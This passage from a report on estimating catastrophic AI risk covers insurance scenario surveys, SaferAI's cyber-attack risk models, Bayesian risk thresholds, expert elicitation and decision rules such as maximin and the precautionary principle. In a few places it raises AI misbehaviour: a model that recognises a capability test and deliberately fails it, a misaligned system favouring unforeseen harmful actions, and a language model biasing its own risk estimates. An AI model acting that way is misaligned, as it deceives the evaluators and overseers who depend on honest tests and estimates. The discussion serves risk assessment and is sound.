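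In the 2026 essay, Carpenter and colleagues go further and argue that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears of AI, because underwriters habitually assess risks with money at stake. The claim is plausible but untested. An insurer that misjudges an imaginary blackout may never find out, because it doesn't lose money as it would on a mispriced policy. The terrorism data call can't provide a track record either, because it has never collected probabilities from insurers. *Dark Speculation* includes a case in which the underwriters share the writers' alarm. A single inflated estimate can then push the total past the point where a regulator would ban or delay a technology, especially in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute it.

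Independence also doesn't solve a problem with how the question is worded. To estimate the loss from a bomb, an insurer needs to know the exact street corner where it goes off. But the chance of a bomb at that corner on a particular morning is practically zero, and the useful probability is that of any similar attack on any similar city. Underwriters who price the exact scenario will therefore produce a figure far too low for the wider danger. If they price the wider danger, they must decide which other events count as similar, and two underwriters could reasonably disagree about that.

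### Exercises that do half the job

War games already produce detailed stories about AI. RAND has run them on loss of control and, according to the essay by Carpenter and colleagues, concluded that governments lack a common framework for analysing and responding to the danger. In a separate RAND exercise from 2024, researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference to how viable their plans were. That result is now dated because models have improved greatly since then. War games can expose confusion over who should act, but systematic estimates of the damage require actuaries and data on insurance policies.

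Lloyd's of London, the specialist insurance market, has studied disaster scenarios for decades, but its exercises are smaller than the government's. Fifty-seven underwriting firms took part in 2023, whereas an official estimate put the number of insurers in the government's 2017 data call at more than 700. Carpenter and colleagues see this as a reason for the government to run an AI version, because it can compel insurers to take part.

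#### The Lloyd's survey

The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriting firms at Lloyd's, has tried to rate AI scenarios specifically. It wrote 65 of them and in April 2025 sent its members a survey of 31 questions. It received 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters. The scenarios covered ten classes of business:

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Accident and health | An AI-controlled water system contaminates drinking water |
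| Aviation and space | AI fails to prevent a satellite collision |
| Financial and professional | Trading algorithms make errors that cause major losses |
| Other casualty | An industrial process malfunctions and pollutes a river |
| Casualty reinsurance | Automated vehicles fail on a large scale |
| Energy | A distribution system fails and businesses lose power |
| Marine | A navigation system fails and a ship runs aground |
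| Property | A smart heating system starts a fire |
| Property reinsurance | Many property losses accumulate |
| Other specialty | A military drone hits the wrong target |

Only four scenarios received enough answers for the association to analyse, with between six and 19 answers each. The association scored each one from 1 to 5 on both viability (roughly, whether the event could happen given how customers use AI) and magnitude, then multiplied the two scores.

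| Scenario | Viability | Magnitude | Overall, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives a professional firm's client bad advice | 2.82 | 3.8 | 10.72 |
| AI malfunction halts a company's systems | 3.42 | 2.87 | 9.82 |
| Self-driving car injures a passenger | 2.6 | 3.15 | 8.19 |
| AI-designed or AI-made product needs a recall | 1.45 | 3.15 | 4.57 |

The association's commentary gives slightly different figures for the advice scenario, 2.73 for viability and 10.37 overall, but reaches the same conclusion. Underwriters were only moderately worried about any of the four scenarios, though they expected the risks to grow. Only 18% of all responses described customers' existing safety procedures as inadequate.

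The association acknowledges that these scores have little evidence behind them. Many respondents found the questions difficult because insurers often do not know whether a customer uses AI and have few claims in which AI played a part, so most answers are based on opinion. Nearly all the percentages for the system-failure scenario are multiples of 12.5, which suggests that there were only eight respondents and that the "quarter" who feared a loss of up to the full policy limit were probably two people.

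The survey is even less useful for severe events, because its modest level of concern is a judgement about individual claims, not catastrophes. Respondents rated magnitude as a share of a typical policy's limit, so the highest score, 5, means that one policy pays out in full. If a faulty model caused 1,000 policies to pay out in full at once, each loss would still score 5. In the Lloyd's Market Association's full list, the note "removed from scenario list" appears beside the two entries on accumulated losses, one for property and one for casualty, and beside the entries on an AI-caused power grid failure and on AI in the planning of terrorist attacks. The list does not include a reason for the removals.

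#### CyberCube's event families

Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, sort events by what goes wrong instead of by which policy might pay. All three work for CyberCube, a company that sells risk models to insurers. They describe six families:

- Legal exposure from the way developers build a model, such as training it on pirated books.
- Bad output that a person then relies on, such as the false citations in a Deloitte report for the Australian government.
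- Bad decisions that an AI system carries out itself, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.
- Physical harm, such as a fatal crash in which a driver was using Tesla's driver-assistance software. A jury awarded $243 million.
- Deliberate misuse, such as a faked video call that led an employee of the engineering firm Arup to pay criminals about $25.6 million.
- Failures in the chain of suppliers behind AI products, including the sudden loss of a model.

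A recent example of the last family involved no technical fault. According to Laux and colleagues, the American government forced the withdrawal of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after it became available, and the model did not return until 1 July. Any company that depended on the model would have lost access at the same time as every other user.

Sorting risks by cause is better than the Lloyd's classes for assessing accumulation, because an insurer can follow a single failure through its cyber, property and professional policies. Laux and colleagues provide a grid where an insurer marks whether each kind of policy covers a family of risks, excludes it or leaves coverage unclear. The paper is subtitled a framework for quantifying risk, but it gives no probabilities or modelled losses.

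The scenario families in the CyberCube paper also overlap. If a criminal hijacked an AI agent through a flawed plug-in and damaged a power station, the event would fit at least three of them. This overlap does no harm in a checklist, but the "Dark Speculation" estimate adds up separate types of disaster, so overlapping types would count the same loss twice. CyberCube also has a commercial interest in its paper's main conclusion, that AI is more than a form of cyber risk and will affect many lines of insurance, since this would widen the market for its models. The paper's examples support the conclusion, as several involve no cyber attack.

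### Unimagined events and cascades

All these exercises leave out disasters that nobody has thought of, so the $110 million in the worked example includes nothing for them. Carpenter and colleagues accept that some disasters will always be missed, and recommend using varied teams of writers and auditing how they choose their stories. They argue that even a biased set of stories is better than none, provided that writers keep adding new events. Another story is worth writing as long as the expected gain in accuracy and prevention exceeds its cost. Each additional story about the same kind of attack will probably add less, but a new kind of danger would make the exercise valuable again.

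A long list of scenarios can also create false confidence. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that analysts who know they have speculated may underestimate what they missed. AI adds an unusual problem because a misaligned system might favour harmful actions that people have not prepared for. Human attackers could also learn from published scenarios, so some may have to stay secret, although secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to criticise them or for insurers to pool what they learn.

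The proponents' better reply is that an unforeseen cause may still produce a familiar kind of damage. A week without a major cloud provider would disrupt mostly the same businesses whether terrorists or a malfunctioning AI agent caused it. The Ashburn figures are therefore a useful starting point for estimating losses from an AI disaster that nobody has described, though the insured loss could differ if policies treat terrorism and AI errors differently. This reply does not apply to harms that build up slowly, which "Dark Speculation" deliberately excludes.

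Cascades are harder to deal with because the simple model assumes that disasters occur independently. One newly discovered weakness could lead to a series of attacks, and damage to a power grid could spread to transport and finance. Suppose, in the earlier example, that one in ten faulty updates also caused the regional blackout. The blackout's average rate would triple, from 1 to 3 in 1,000 years, and the total expected loss would rise from $110 million to $210 million a year. The extra $100 million comes entirely from the link between the two scenarios, so underwriters would miss it if they assessed each one separately.

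Carpenter and colleagues reply that analysts can build such links into the model and that writers can base a story on a cascade. Both are possible, but each link needs its own probability, and there is no more data on the links than on the disasters themselves. They also concede that AI disasters might be so much larger than terrorist attacks that a data call for them would barely resemble the present one. They still favour an experiment, noting that people considered terrorism uninsurable in the autumn of 2001 and that the existing programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year. An AI version that also asked for probabilities would probably cost more, and insurers would have to pay for their own staff's time.

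The Ashburn exercise assumes that cloud service returns within 168 hours, which rules out many of the secondary failures that a longer outage could cause. With little change to the exercise, the Treasury could run a first test of these cascading failures by asking insurers to estimate losses from the same attack with a month-long outage.

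## Models that build a probability from expert judgement

The Ashburn exercise produced a loss but no probability. Nuclear engineers also deal with accidents with little or no record, and they estimate the probability by breaking each accident into smaller failures they have seen. In 1975 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the first large study of this kind. Researchers have recently begun to adapt the method to AI.

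### How nuclear engineers estimate an unseen accident

Engineers call the method probabilistic risk assessment. According to the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, a guide for the public, it works roughly as follows:

1. Analysts choose an initiating event, such as a burst cooling pipe, and estimate how often it happens.
2. They draw an event tree, which branches at each safety system according to whether the system works or fails. Each path through the tree is one possible accident.
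3. For each safety system they draw a fault tree, which traces the system's failure back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it.
4. They estimate the frequency of every path that ends in a damaged reactor core, and add these frequencies together.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *PRA Nuclear Power Safety* illustrates an event tree with deliberately inflated numbers. In its example, a reactor loses its normal water supply, and any of five backup systems might replace it. One of these, a pump not designed for the job, is good enough only 5% of the time. The core is damaged only if all five fail, and the chance of that is 0.3%. If the normal supply failed once every ten years, this sequence of failures would damage the core about three times in 10,000 years.

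In a fault tree, analysts multiply the probabilities of failures that must all happen. Where any one failure is enough, they work out the chance that none happens and subtract it from one. Suppose two pumps each fail one time in 100, and cooling stops only if both fail. If the failures are independent, the chance is 1 in 10,000. But if both pumps share a power supply that fails one time in 1,000, the chance rises to about 11 in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the power supply.

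The method works when engineers can list the ways a plant might fail, have records for its parts and know which parts could fail from a shared cause. A reactor meets these conditions fairly well. Its design is fixed and many plants use similar pumps and valves, so an appendix to one NRC risk model can give a probability for each basic failure.

Even so, the results are disputed. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, critics said that these assessments made major accidents look much rarer than a simple count of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima would suggest, and that they had not predicted what happened at Fukushima. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, report that a commissioner at the NRC thought the count was oversimplified and that the complaint about prediction misunderstood what the models are for. They add that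 the NRC never bases a decision on the results alone.

The methods nuclear engineers use to estimate risk fit frontier AI much less well. A language model has no parts with known failure rates, its developer may replace it within months, and an attacker who fails at one step can try another way. Researchers therefore have to ask specialists for many of the numbers that a nuclear engineer would look up.

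### A six-step method for AI

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risks, propose a method for building a probability from expert judgement. They developed it on cyber attacks.

1. Choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a target and a form of attack. The categories in the paper allow 560 combinations, so analysts keep the plausible ones, favouring those with precedents and those where AI would probably help.
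2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the steps that must succeed, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate each of these figures for a world without AI, using records of past attacks.
4. Choose evidence of what AI can do. In practice this means benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing models.
5. Ask specialists how each figure would change if attackers had AI of a given ability.
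6. Combine the answers into a range for the total loss.

The calculation itself is simple:

expected loss per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, where each chance assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

Linking a benchmark to real attacks is the hardest part. The researchers pick about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they ask specialists to imagine an AI that can nearly always solve it and anything easier, but usually fails at anything harder. The specialists then estimate, for example, the chance that a criminal group with this AI could write a certain kind of malware. Each specialist gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between them. The specialists then discuss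 their answers and estimate again.

These models use a form of expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting and combining specialists' probability estimates. Specialists give extremes as well as a best guess, which is meant to reduce overconfidence. A single scenario can take them up to a month of part-time work.

Murray and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer would notice false estimates. They falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one person checking estimates for attacks without AI, where there are precedents for comparison.

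#### A worked chain

The numbers below are invented. They describe criminals who break into company networks and lock the computers until the victim pays.

| Estimate | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of spreading through it | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of escaping detection | 50% | 50% |
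| Chance of locking the computers | 40% | 50% |
| Damage per successful attack | $5 million | $6 million |
| Expected loss per year | $100 million | $486 million |

No single estimate rises by more than half, but the expected loss nearly quintuples. Errors multiply in the same way. If all seven estimates in the right-hand column are 25% too high, the total is 4.8 times too high, and the true loss with AI is about $102 million, almost the same as the loss without AI.

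When the seven estimates are multiplied together, errors in different directions partly cancel. If each estimate is typically off by a factor of 1.25, independently of the others, the product is typically off by a factor of about 1.8. But specialists who read the same reports may well err in the same direction. For events that nobody has seen, each estimate could plausibly be off by a factor of two, and if all seven erred in the same direction, the product would be off by a factor of 128.

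#### From single estimates to a range

To reflect the specialists' uncertainty in the final estimate, the researchers turn each answer into a probability curve. A computer then draws one value from each of a single specialist's curves, multiplies the values and repeats the process many times. Using one specialist's curves at a time keeps a pessimist's high estimates together instead of averaging them with other specialists' estimates at every step.

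The resulting range is easy to misread because it covers uncertainty about the average yearly loss, not the difference between a normal year and a terrible one. If every specialist agreed on the earlier example of a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of losing $100 billion, the method would produce a $10 million average with almost no uncertainty. This is a serious gap for the disasters this report covers, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the method probably underestimates risks with extreme losses. They recommend modelling those risks separately.

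### Nine models of AI-assisted cyber attacks

A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), presents nine risk models. The models cover attacks ranging from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, including ransomware and sabotage of infrastructure.

Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The scenario had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert made up to 50 estimates per round. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers instructed Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. One human expert then checked its answers for implausible values.

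The study compares a world without AI to two worlds in which AI has different levels of hacking ability. The first level is that of the best models of autumn 2025, which solved 55% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and 12.5% of those in BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. The second is that of a hypothetical AI that can solve every task in both. Given the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the hypothetical level probably better represents the models of late 2026.

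#### What drove the increase

At the 2025 level, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest rise in email fraud. They were higher still with the hypothetical AI.

The researchers divided the credit for each increase among the four factors in proportion to the logarithm of each factor's change. In the worked chain above, the chance of success rises by a factor of 2.25 and would get about 51% of the credit. Attempts per group would get 26%, and the number of groups and the damage about 12% each. In the study, no factor dominated across the scenarios, though the number of attempts never contributed the most. AI seemed to increase both the quantity and the quality of attacks.

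AI's help also varied by stage of attack. In their summary, Murray and colleagues name three stages where AI helped most: getting into the network, running malicious code and causing the final damage. Their detailed results add two more, moving through the network and gaining greater privileges within it. AI did not help consistently in every scenario at any of the five stages.

The two scenarios where losses fell are a reason for caution about the method. Taken literally, the figures mean that the AI of 2025 made states worse at espionage and criminals worse at extorting large companies. Losses fell partly because Claude expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers. The rest of the fall is a statistical side effect of Claude's ranges, which were narrower and more symmetrical than those in the no-AI estimates and so removed the rare high values that had raised the average.

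#### Language models as estimators

Both the human experts and Claude estimated the ransomware scenario, so their answers can be compared directly. Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower. When the estimates are multiplied together, the humans' figure for the increase in total risk could be more than ten times Claude's.

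Claude also sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI, which is inconsistent with the rules of the exercise. The humans' uncertainty grew as they considered more advanced AI, but Claude's did not grow in any clear pattern. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low and too confident, but there is no human estimate of AI's effect to check them against.

Murray and colleagues call the use of language models experimental and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They think the results are still useful for comparisons, such as which stage of an attack to defend first. These comparisons are also uncertain, because a different estimator might have produced a different ranking. The models assume that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders do not respond, which raises the estimates. They also leave out entirely new kinds of attack,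 which lowers the estimates.

### Bayesian networks and thresholds

A company or regulator may only need to know whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, not the size of a loss in dollars. A risk threshold is a stated level of harm, probability or capability that triggers a duty or a requirement to stop. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, argue that developers' present thresholds for cyber attacks rely too much on vague words such as "meaningful" and on yes-or-no answers. They propose calculating a probability with a Bayesian network and revising it as evidence arrives.

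A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables. Each variable has a set of possible states, and each link shows how one variable's state changes the probabilities of another's. In a small example with invented numbers, developers estimate before testing that a new model has a 20% chance of being able to carry out a whole cyber attack alone. If it can, the chance of a major attack on hospitals within a year is 10%, and if it cannot, 1%. The overall chance of such an attack is therefore 2.8%.

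The developers then run a test that a capable model passes 90% of the time and an incapable one 20% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is capable rises to 53%, and the chance of a major attack rises to about 5.8%, which is above a threshold of 5%. If the model fails, the chance of a major attack drops to about 1.3%.

The answer depends heavily on how far the test can be trusted. If a model able to pass would recognise the test and deliberately fail it half the time, a failed test would lower the chance of an attack only to 2.3%. Murray and colleagues expect this problem to outweigh every other source of error in their method, because hidden abilities would make the estimates from all the risk models too low at once.

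Jackson and colleagues favour these networks because they can combine test results, incident data and expert opinion, and because anyone can see which assumption led to which result. But Jackson and colleagues do not offer a finished threshold. They accept that there may be too little data to fill in a complex network, and that deciding how much risk is intolerable is a social question rather than a statistical one.

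#### Comparing the two approaches

In September, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reported on a workshop where twenty-two experts discussed both proposals. Its lead writers include people behind each proposal, so it is not an independent review, though it is frank about the weaknesses of both.

The proposals are more alike than their names suggest, since Murray's team also uses a Bayesian network to combine its estimates. They differ mainly in focus. The scenario method models one attack in detail and estimates the damage, which helps defenders find the weakest step. The threshold method covers a wider system, including defences, and is used to judge whether the danger has passed a limit.

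Modelling a wider system requires many more probabilities. A yes-or-no variable that depends on ten other yes-or-no variables needs a probability for each of their 1,024 combinations. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, so they are poorly suited to cases where attackers change tactics in response to better defences and defenders then respond again.

### What the workshop left open

Participants broadly agreed that benchmarks are not enough on their own, because a benchmark can show that an ability exists but not how often someone will use it to do harm. They also expected the field to need several risk models instead of one. A decision-maker has more reason to trust models that give similar answers from different assumptions. If the answers differ, comparing the models shows which assumption matters.

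Covering all the dangers is a harder problem, because any set of scenarios leaves some out. Many current methods may therefore in effect give only a lower bound on the total risk. Nobody has an objective test for when a set of scenarios is large enough.

Dependence between the steps could cause even larger errors. Suppose specialists think a new AI is equally likely to be a strong hacker or a weak one. A strong one would succeed at each of four steps 90% of the time, and a weak one 10%. Each step then has an average success rate of 50%, and multiplying the four averages gives about 6%. But a strong hacker would complete all four steps about 66% of the time and a weak one almost never, so the overall chance of completing all four is about 33%.

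The scenario method avoids part of this problem by asking for estimates at a fixed level of AI ability, but it does not capture every link. For example, more criminals will probably attempt attacks if attacks become more likely to succeed, and Murray and colleagues leave that link out. Adding links soon takes a lot of work, because a model with five factors has ten pairs to consider and one with ten factors has 45. Jackson and colleagues warn in their workshop report that estimating so many uncertain links could cancel out the benefit of including them.

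Validation is the most fundamental of these problems. Modellers can check a flood model against decades of floods, but no AI catastrophe has happened yet. Participants suggested testing parts of a model instead. For instance, researchers could run an experiment to measure how much AI helps novice hackers with one step of an attack, then compare the result with the experts' estimate. They could also test whether the model's conclusions hold under reasonable changes to the inputs, though a model that passes this test could still be wrong.

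### How far to trust the experts

Specialists disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%. Superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records on shorter-term questions, gave a median of 0.38%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but this did little to close the gap.

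The ransomware study shows that experts still disagree when the questions are narrower. Its nine experts differed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and their quantity estimates spread further apart as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert, who had apparently overlooked the no-AI estimate, gave a figure a third as large.

The researchers also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they arguably should if they respect their colleagues' judgement. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, individual experts scored from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. Some experts apparently knew when their estimates were far from the group's, and others did not. The scores measure agreement rather than accuracy, since the whole group could be wrong.

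Forecasters' accuracy on rare events is very hard to establish, because a period without disasters is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, just as it is weak evidence that AI is safe. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1 in 1,000 chance, when the true chance is 1 in 100. There is a 37% chance that none of them happens, so even 100 forecasts, far more than most specialists ever make about catastrophes, would often fail to reveal a tenfold error.

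The workshop considered superforecasters as a partial substitute for specialists, but it is unclear whether their skill carries over to technical questions such as how much a model helps with one step of an attack. Language models would be much cheaper, but some participants doubted their validity. The report also raises the concern that using them is circular, because the systems estimating the danger are of the same kind as those that pose it. A more capable model might have reasons to bias its answers.

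### Whether a weak number is better than none

The best argument for publishing uncertain numbers is that other people can find the mistakes in them. Two experts who both call a risk "significant" may not notice that they disagree, but if one puts the chance of an attacker getting into a network at 10% and the other at 60%, they know which estimate to debate.

Numerical estimates are also useful because later data can show them to be wrong. One of the SaferAI models predicts a large rise in certain ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Murray and colleagues expect the rise to be big enough for security companies to see in their data. If it does not appear, the model needs revision, but a rise would be weaker evidence for the model than it looks, because AI, defences and criminal habits are all changing at the same time.

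The main objection to complex models is that their detail can be mistaken for knowledge. A chain of 14 guesses is not necessarily more accurate than a single guess. Several workshop participants doubted that the available data justified complex models and thought simpler ones might be more reliable.

In the worked chain, a safeguard that halves an attacker's chance of getting into the network also halves the expected loss, whether the true loss is $100 million or $10 billion. A defender can compare safeguards this way without knowing the total loss. This doesn't hold if attackers have another way in. If two independent routes each work 10% of the time, at least one works 19% of the time, and halving the chance on one route lowers the combined chance only to 14.5%.

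Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release is harder, because the estimate of total risk has to be right. An estimate that covers only some of the dangers, and does not exaggerate them, can show that the risk is above a limit but not that it is below one.

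## Rules for deciding when the probability is unreliable

In a hypothetical case, a new AI model would bring society $10 billion in benefits but might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. Specialists put the probability of the disaster anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, so the expected loss runs from $100 million to $100 billion. Someone has to decide whether to release the model before the specialists agree, and the main rules for deciding lead to different decisions.

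| Rule | Procedure | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost and benefit | Release if the benefit exceeds probability × loss | Release if the probability is below 1%, hold if it is above |
| Maximin | Choose the option with the best worst case | Hold |
| Precautionary principle, strong form | Hold until the developer shows that the release is safe | Hold |
| Fixed ceiling | Release if the probability is below a limit set in advance | Depends on the limit and on which estimate has to meet it |
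| Robust choice | Choose an option with acceptable results across the whole range | Hold, or a limited release if one is possible |

### Expected cost and benefit

The 1% in the table is the break-even probability, $10 billion divided by $1 trillion. An analyst who knows the break-even point may not need an exact estimate. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommends break-even analysis for "bounded uncertainty", in which analysts know the range of an unknown but not which values within it are more likely. In an example from his *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion. The regulator should adopt it because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost.

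Break-even analysis can't settle whether to release the model, because the break-even probability of 1% lies inside the range. An analyst could reduce the range to one number, but that number depends on the method. If every probability in the range is equally likely, the average is about 5% and the expected loss is $50 billion. If every order of magnitude is equally likely, the average is 1.4% and the expected loss is $14 billion. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 0.3%, and the expected loss is $3 billion. The first two results support holding the model back, and the third supports releasing it. Sunstein considers it arbitrary to treat unknown probabilities as equal, since nobody has a reason to believe that they are.

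The best argument for cost-benefit analysis is that, over many decisions, it directs money to where it prevents the most harm. Its main weakness is that officials may leave out whatever they cannot measure. Farber (2011), in *Uncertainty*, gives the example of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which refused to discuss terrorist attacks in its environmental impact statements because it could not quantify the risk.

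### When the worst losses dominate

The example fixes the loss at $1 trillion, but a real disaster could be worse. Suppose that $1 trillion is the minimum and that a loss ten times as large is ten times as rare, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. If the analyst caps losses at $10 trillion, the average disaster costs $3.3 trillion and the break-even probability falls from 1% to 0.3%. A cap of $100 trillion lowers it to 0.18%, and a cap of $1,000 trillion to 0.13%. Each tenfold increase in the cap adds another $2.3 trillion to the average, so the average grows without limit as the cap rises.

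Weitzman (2009) derived a stronger result, his "dismal theorem", in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. Even if outcomes follow a bell curve, analysts must estimate its width from limited data, with few observations of extreme events. Allowing for errors in that estimate produces a fat tail, in which probability falls only slowly as outcomes become more extreme. An extra dollar is also worth more to people the poorer they are. In Weitzman's model, its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, and faster than the probability of such low consumption falls. The expected value of protecting a little future consumption is therefore infinite.

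The theorem depends on three assumptions:

- People remain averse to risk however little they have left.
- Nothing known in advance makes a very wide spread of outcomes extremely unlikely.
- The possible damage has no known upper limit.

Nobody can act on an infinite number, so Weitzman sets a floor under consumption, based on how much society values its own survival. If that value is 1,000 times consumption per person, society should give up about 83% of its consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If it is 100 times, roughly what studies suggest for an individual life, the formula gives 33%, so the policy depends heavily on a number nobody knows. Weitzman admits he does not know how much caution the theorem requires, but he objects to analysts who round small, uncertain probabilities down to zero.

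#### Nordhaus's reply

The economist William Nordhaus thinks these assumptions are too strong. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines an asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's assumptions about how people value consumption, the world should pay no matter how small the chance of a collision. Nordhaus finds this unrealistic and would treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

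Nordhaus also argues that a fat tail is not enough for the theorem to hold. In his simplified model, a standard measure of risk aversion must also exceed the tail's power-law exponent by more than one. He estimated exponents of roughly 2.3 to 4.5 from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Even the fattest of these tails would require risk aversion above 3.3, whereas Weitzman uses a value of 2. Weitzman's own distribution has a much fatter tail, for which any risk aversion is enough, but Nordhaus sees little reason to think it is the right one.

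This evidence is not very reassuring about AI, because the years from 1950 to 2007 contain no global catastrophe and Weitzman's argument is about events outside past experience. Nordhaus could also use ice-core data to set an upper limit on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, but nobody has found a comparable limit for AI.

His most useful objection for a decision about AI is that the theorem contains no policy choice. If no policy can stop the worst asteroids, they should not affect the choice of policy. Similarly, a decision on one AI release should depend on how much that release changes the probability of disaster.

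Weitzman's *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) answered an earlier version of the critique. He granted that Nordhaus had a point about how to combine climate studies, but thought that even a 2% chance of extreme warming, instead of 5%, would be disturbing. He added that many formulas fit the damage from mild warming equally well but give enormously different results for severe warming. Formulas that fit small AI losses equally well could also give very different estimates of severe ones.

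Nordhaus offers a practical test, which he illustrates with building codes. Suppose that planning for a once-in-100-years earthquake means keeping buildings 100 metres from a fault. Planners can repeat the analysis with rarer earthquakes. If the distance barely changes, they can ignore the tail, but if it grows to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, the tail is determining the policy. The tail also determines the decision about the release if the release's losses follow the power law above, because the break-even probability keeps falling as the cap rises.

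### Maximin

Maximin avoids the problem by not using probabilities. The decision-maker finds the worst possible result of each option and chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. At worst, releasing the model causes a net loss of $990 billion and holding it back causes no loss, so the company would hold it back even if the chance of disaster were 1 in a billion.

The philosopher John Rawls defended the rule for special circumstances. As Sunstein explains, Rawls set three conditions:

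- Nobody can assign reliable probabilities.
- The chooser cares little about gaining more than the safe option guarantees.
- The other options could have intolerable results.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. He illustrates the rule with a choice between two gambles. In the first, the player either wins $100 or is shot. In the second, the player either wins $50 or gets a slap on the wrist. When the probabilities are unknown, most people would find it foolhardy to risk being shot for an extra $50.

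Sunstein replies that policy choices are rarely so easy. Eliminating the worst cases from AI would also eliminate large gains in health and income. A society that faced 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability might spend everything on the first few, leaving nothing for serious harms that were 90% likely. He rejects another common objection to maximin, that it implies infinite risk aversion, because that objection assumes people know the probabilities.

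Sunstein's own conditions are less strict than Rawls's. Under Knightian uncertainty, he thinks maximin makes most sense if one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and choosing safety does not cost an extreme amount. The release clearly meets the first condition. Whether it meets the other two depends on how much $10 billion matters to the person deciding. Because the specialists gave a range of estimates, this is not pure Knightian uncertainty, and Sunstein would be reluctant to use maximin if even the highest estimate were tiny. His earlier article *Maximin* (2020) also warns against blocking technologies that have a small or unknown chance of extraordinary benefits.

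Maximin also depends on which worst cases people think of. If the new model could stop a pandemic that would cost $2 trillion, withholding it has a worse worst case than releasing it, so the rule favours release.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle has weak and strong forms. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, contains a weak one, which says that governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This form still requires an estimate of the probability, because whether a measure is cost-effective depends on it. For example, a $1 billion safeguard that would halve the chance of disaster from the release is worth buying only if that chance is above 0.2%.

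A strong form of the precautionary principle requires the developer to prove that its product is safe. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, quotes a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and for safety protocols that would make such systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". No developer could meet that standard while credible specialists put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10. The argument for the strong form is that the developer should have to supply the evidence because it knows the most about the model and profits from it.

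According to the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, the main objection to the principle is that it forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. If Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos Preview from everyone, for example, Mozilla could not have used it to fix flaws in Firefox. Past applications are also a reason to be careful about using the principle. Sunstein notes that writers once used such arguments against nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and he thinks those examples now look badly out of date.

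### A fixed ceiling on tolerable risk

A company or legislature can instead set a maximum risk in advance and forbid any release that exceeds it. Engineers set such goals for other products. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of requiring that no single failure cause a death.

Suppose a rule allows a company to release a model only if the chance of disaster is no higher than 1 in 1,000, and the lowest estimate is under that limit but the highest is over it. The rule must then also specify who makes the estimate and whether the average or the highest figure has to be within the limit. If the highest figure has to be, the company cannot release the model.

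A ceiling is attractive because people can agree on it before a particular product, with its profits and deadlines, is at stake. It also protects people who would bear the risk without sharing the benefit. Its main fault is that it ignores the size of the benefit, so a model that would cure a common cancer has to meet the same limit as one that writes slightly better advertisements. A ceiling for each release also does not limit the total risk across releases. If 100 releases each carry a 1 in 1,000 risk of disaster and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 9.5%.

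### Robust choice

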